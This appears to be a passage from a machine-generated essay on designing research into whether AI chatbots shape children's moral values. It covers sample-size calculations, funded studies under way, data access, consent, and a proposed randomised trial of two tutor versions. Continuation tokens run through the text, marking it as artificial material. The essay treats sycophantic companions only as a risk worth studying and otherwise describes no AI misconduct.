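If researchers randomise whole classes instead of individual children, they need many more children, because classmates share a teacher and influence one another. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that lies between classes. If it is 0.1 and each class has 25 children, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, to about 5,340 children, or 214 classes, in each group. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues warn that ignoring classes when analysing data like theirs could raise the rate of false positives to as much as 30%.

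Studies that encourage some families to use AI and compare them with other families need the largest samples. Suppose an offer raises the share of children using a chatbot from 40% to 60%. Only a fifth of the children change their behavior, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on them becomes a difference of 0.02 between the groups. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 children in each group. The offer must also affect children's values only through chatbot use and not, for instance, by starting family conversations about AI.

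Changes in parent–child similarity are also hard to detect. Researchers would need about 15,500 families in each group to distinguish the correlations of 0.32 and 0.29 in the earlier illustration. A trial large enough to detect a shift in average values could therefore easily miss a weakening of family influence.

### Studies under way

Louis Tay, a psychologist at Purdue University, is leading the project closest to moral development. Brouk reports in *$3.5M grant to aid Purdue Psychological Sciences researcher’s examination of AI* that Tay and two collaborators at the University of Toronto will spend three years building "reflective coaches", chatbots meant to encourage self-awareness, contact with other people and good character instead of dependence. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds the project, says the team plans to use experiments, long-term data and measures of behaviour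 such as phone use. According to the foundation, the team conjectures that chatbots designed for short-term satisfaction may not develop virtues and could even cause "moral atrophy".

This work could show whether a carefully designed chatbot improves character more than an ordinary one, and whether any gain lasts. Neither description mentions a sample of children, although Brouk's article discusses teenagers at length. Even a positive result would not show how years of using a commercial homework assistant affect a ten-year-old. Tay already advises parents to keep children and teenagers away from AI companions, so it would help if the team published its planned outcome measures and analyses in advance.

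Thao Ha's team at Arizona State University is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months, according to the university's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026). Data from their phones should show whether a teenager turned to a chatbot before or after a relationship got worse. But the teenagers will choose how they use AI, so differences between them may have other causes. The team plans to measure relationships, mental health and school achievement, but not moral values. With 300 people, the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if it were about 0.16 or larger.

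ANU Reporter's *We need to chat to our kids about AI chatbots* describes one-hour online interviews with Australian children. Such interviews can show children's understanding of chatbots but not how the children change over time. The Youth AI Safety Institute plans repeated surveys and longitudinal studies, according to Common Sense Media. For now there is little research on attachment to AI, let alone on values. Brookings reports that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy papers and reports on children and AI, and that about 5% of them, perhaps two documents, covered relationships and attachment.

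OpenAI is paying for some of the next studies. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million in total, up to $1 million per project, for research on ages 13 to 17. One grant might cover a moderately large trial. The priorities include empathy, identity and friendship but not moral values, and the age range excludes younger children, whose values are probably changing fastest. OpenAI assesses whether applicants can produce trustworthy findings, even ones unfavourable to AI companies. But it may prefer studies of ChatGPT, and it encourages but does not require publication, so unwelcome results could stay unpublished.

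OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, from November 2026, describes better terms for a separate $2 million contribution to an international research network. The network's researchers keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. The money supports shared tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. If those tools included a good measure of moral behaviour, separate studies could combine their results.

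### Changing products, private data and possible harm

Companies may replace a model several times during a three-year study, so children who start in September and children who start in March may talk with quite different systems under the same name. Researchers can estimate the effect of having whatever product is current, or they can use one version of a downloadable model throughout. Studying the current product is more realistic, but the results may not apply to the next one. Using a single version makes it clearer what caused a change, though children may lose interest in it once better models appear.

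Only AI companies know exactly which model version answered a child and under which instructions. They can also randomly assign reply styles to millions of users, which outside researchers can't do without their help. According to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*, the G7's digital ministers have called for better access to data on how digital services affect children. Such access would help most if it covered model versions and past experiments as well as hours of use.

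Donated chats raise problems that anonymous surveys don't. A girl can agree to share her conversation, but the friend whose secret it contains hasn't agreed. Researchers should get the child's consent as well as a parent's, explain who will read her messages, and let her withdraw later. OpenAI requires grant applicants who want to study minors to explain how they will handle consent, privacy and disclosures of harm, as any serious ethics committee would.

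No responsible ethics committee would approve a trial that gave ten-year-olds a flattering companion for two years to test whether it made them selfish. American federal rules generally allow research with no direct benefit to the child only if the risk is minimal or slightly higher. Researchers can still randomly assign children to an improved product, such as a less sycophantic version of one they already use, or compare two versions that experts consider equally acceptable. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) uses simulation, which avoids exposing children to the risk. Simulation could help researchers find dangerous replies before a trial, but it can't establish what a real child would come to value.

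### One feasible study

A trial could compare two versions of a school AI tutor that respond differently when a child brings up a quarrel. The "discussion" version would ask what happened, explain how the other person might feel and help the child decide what to do. The "referral" version would respond kindly, suggest a suitable person to talk to and return to schoolwork. Neither would flatter the child, and both would follow the same procedure if a child seemed to be in danger. It would be fair to randomly assign children to the two versions because it isn't clear which is better for them. Talking with an AI could either improve their moral thinking or replace more useful conversations with people.

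The researchers would recruit nine-year-olds through schools and randomly assign each child within a class to one of the two versions. The children would use it for two school years and take the final tests a year after access ended, at about twelve. The study would estimate how much access to the discussion version, rather than the referral version, changes their moral behaviour on average. Many children might never mention a quarrel, since only a third of the Australian users whom Herbert and colleagues surveyed had asked for advice about what to do in a situation. If only a third of the children in this study did so, the effect on those children would have to be 0.3 to produce an average effect of 0.1. Both versions would therefore ask each child once a week whether they wanted to talk about anything that had happened with other people.

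The main outcome would be each child's average score on eight short tasks in which doing the right thing means giving something up. Children could share prizes, honestly report private coin tosses, make up for a loss they had caused, or keep another child's harmless secret when telling it would earn a reward. No task would repeat one of the tutor's examples. The researchers would test children at the start, after one and two years, and at the end. They would also use the picture survey, interviews about unfamiliar quarrels, and classmates' reports of who makes up after a fight. One parent of each child would complete a values questionnaire, but the trial would be too small to detect a modest change in the similarity between parents' and children's values.

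If starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.4, adjusting for starting scores would remove 16% of the variance, and the trial would need about 1,320 children per group at the end to detect an effect of 0.1. If a quarter of the children dropped out, researchers would have to recruit 1,760 per group, or 3,520 in all, from about 235 classes with 15 willing children each. Randomising within classes avoids the 3.4-fold increase in sample size that randomising whole classes would require, but friends might show each other their tutor's replies. If this reduced the effect by a tenth, the trial would need about 23% more children.

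Both versions would run on the same downloadable model. The researchers would keep it unchanged for the two years except for urgent safety fixes, which they would make to both versions on the same day. Every month they would give each version the same 200 written quarrels to check that the replies still differed as intended. They would also ask children about their use of other chatbots, since they couldn't stop them from using ChatGPT at home. Public money would fund the trial, and no AI company would have a say in the analysis or publication.

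Parents would give consent, and children would renew their own agreement each year. A university would store the conversations and remove names, including those of friends. Neither parents nor teachers could read the conversations, and everyone would know this from the start. Trained staff would do same-day reviews of messages that suggested danger. An independent board could stop the trial if either group was clearly doing worse.

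The researchers would publish their analysis plan before recruiting anyone and would count every child in the group assigned by lottery, even those who hardly used the tutor. The margin of error would be about 0.07 in either direction, so a finding of no difference would rule out an effect of 0.1. It would not show that companions are harmless or that the tutor has no effect compared with having no AI. If children in the discussion group gave better reasons in the interviews but were no more honest or willing to make amends in the tasks, they would probably have learned what to say about a quarrel without internalizing the value behind it.
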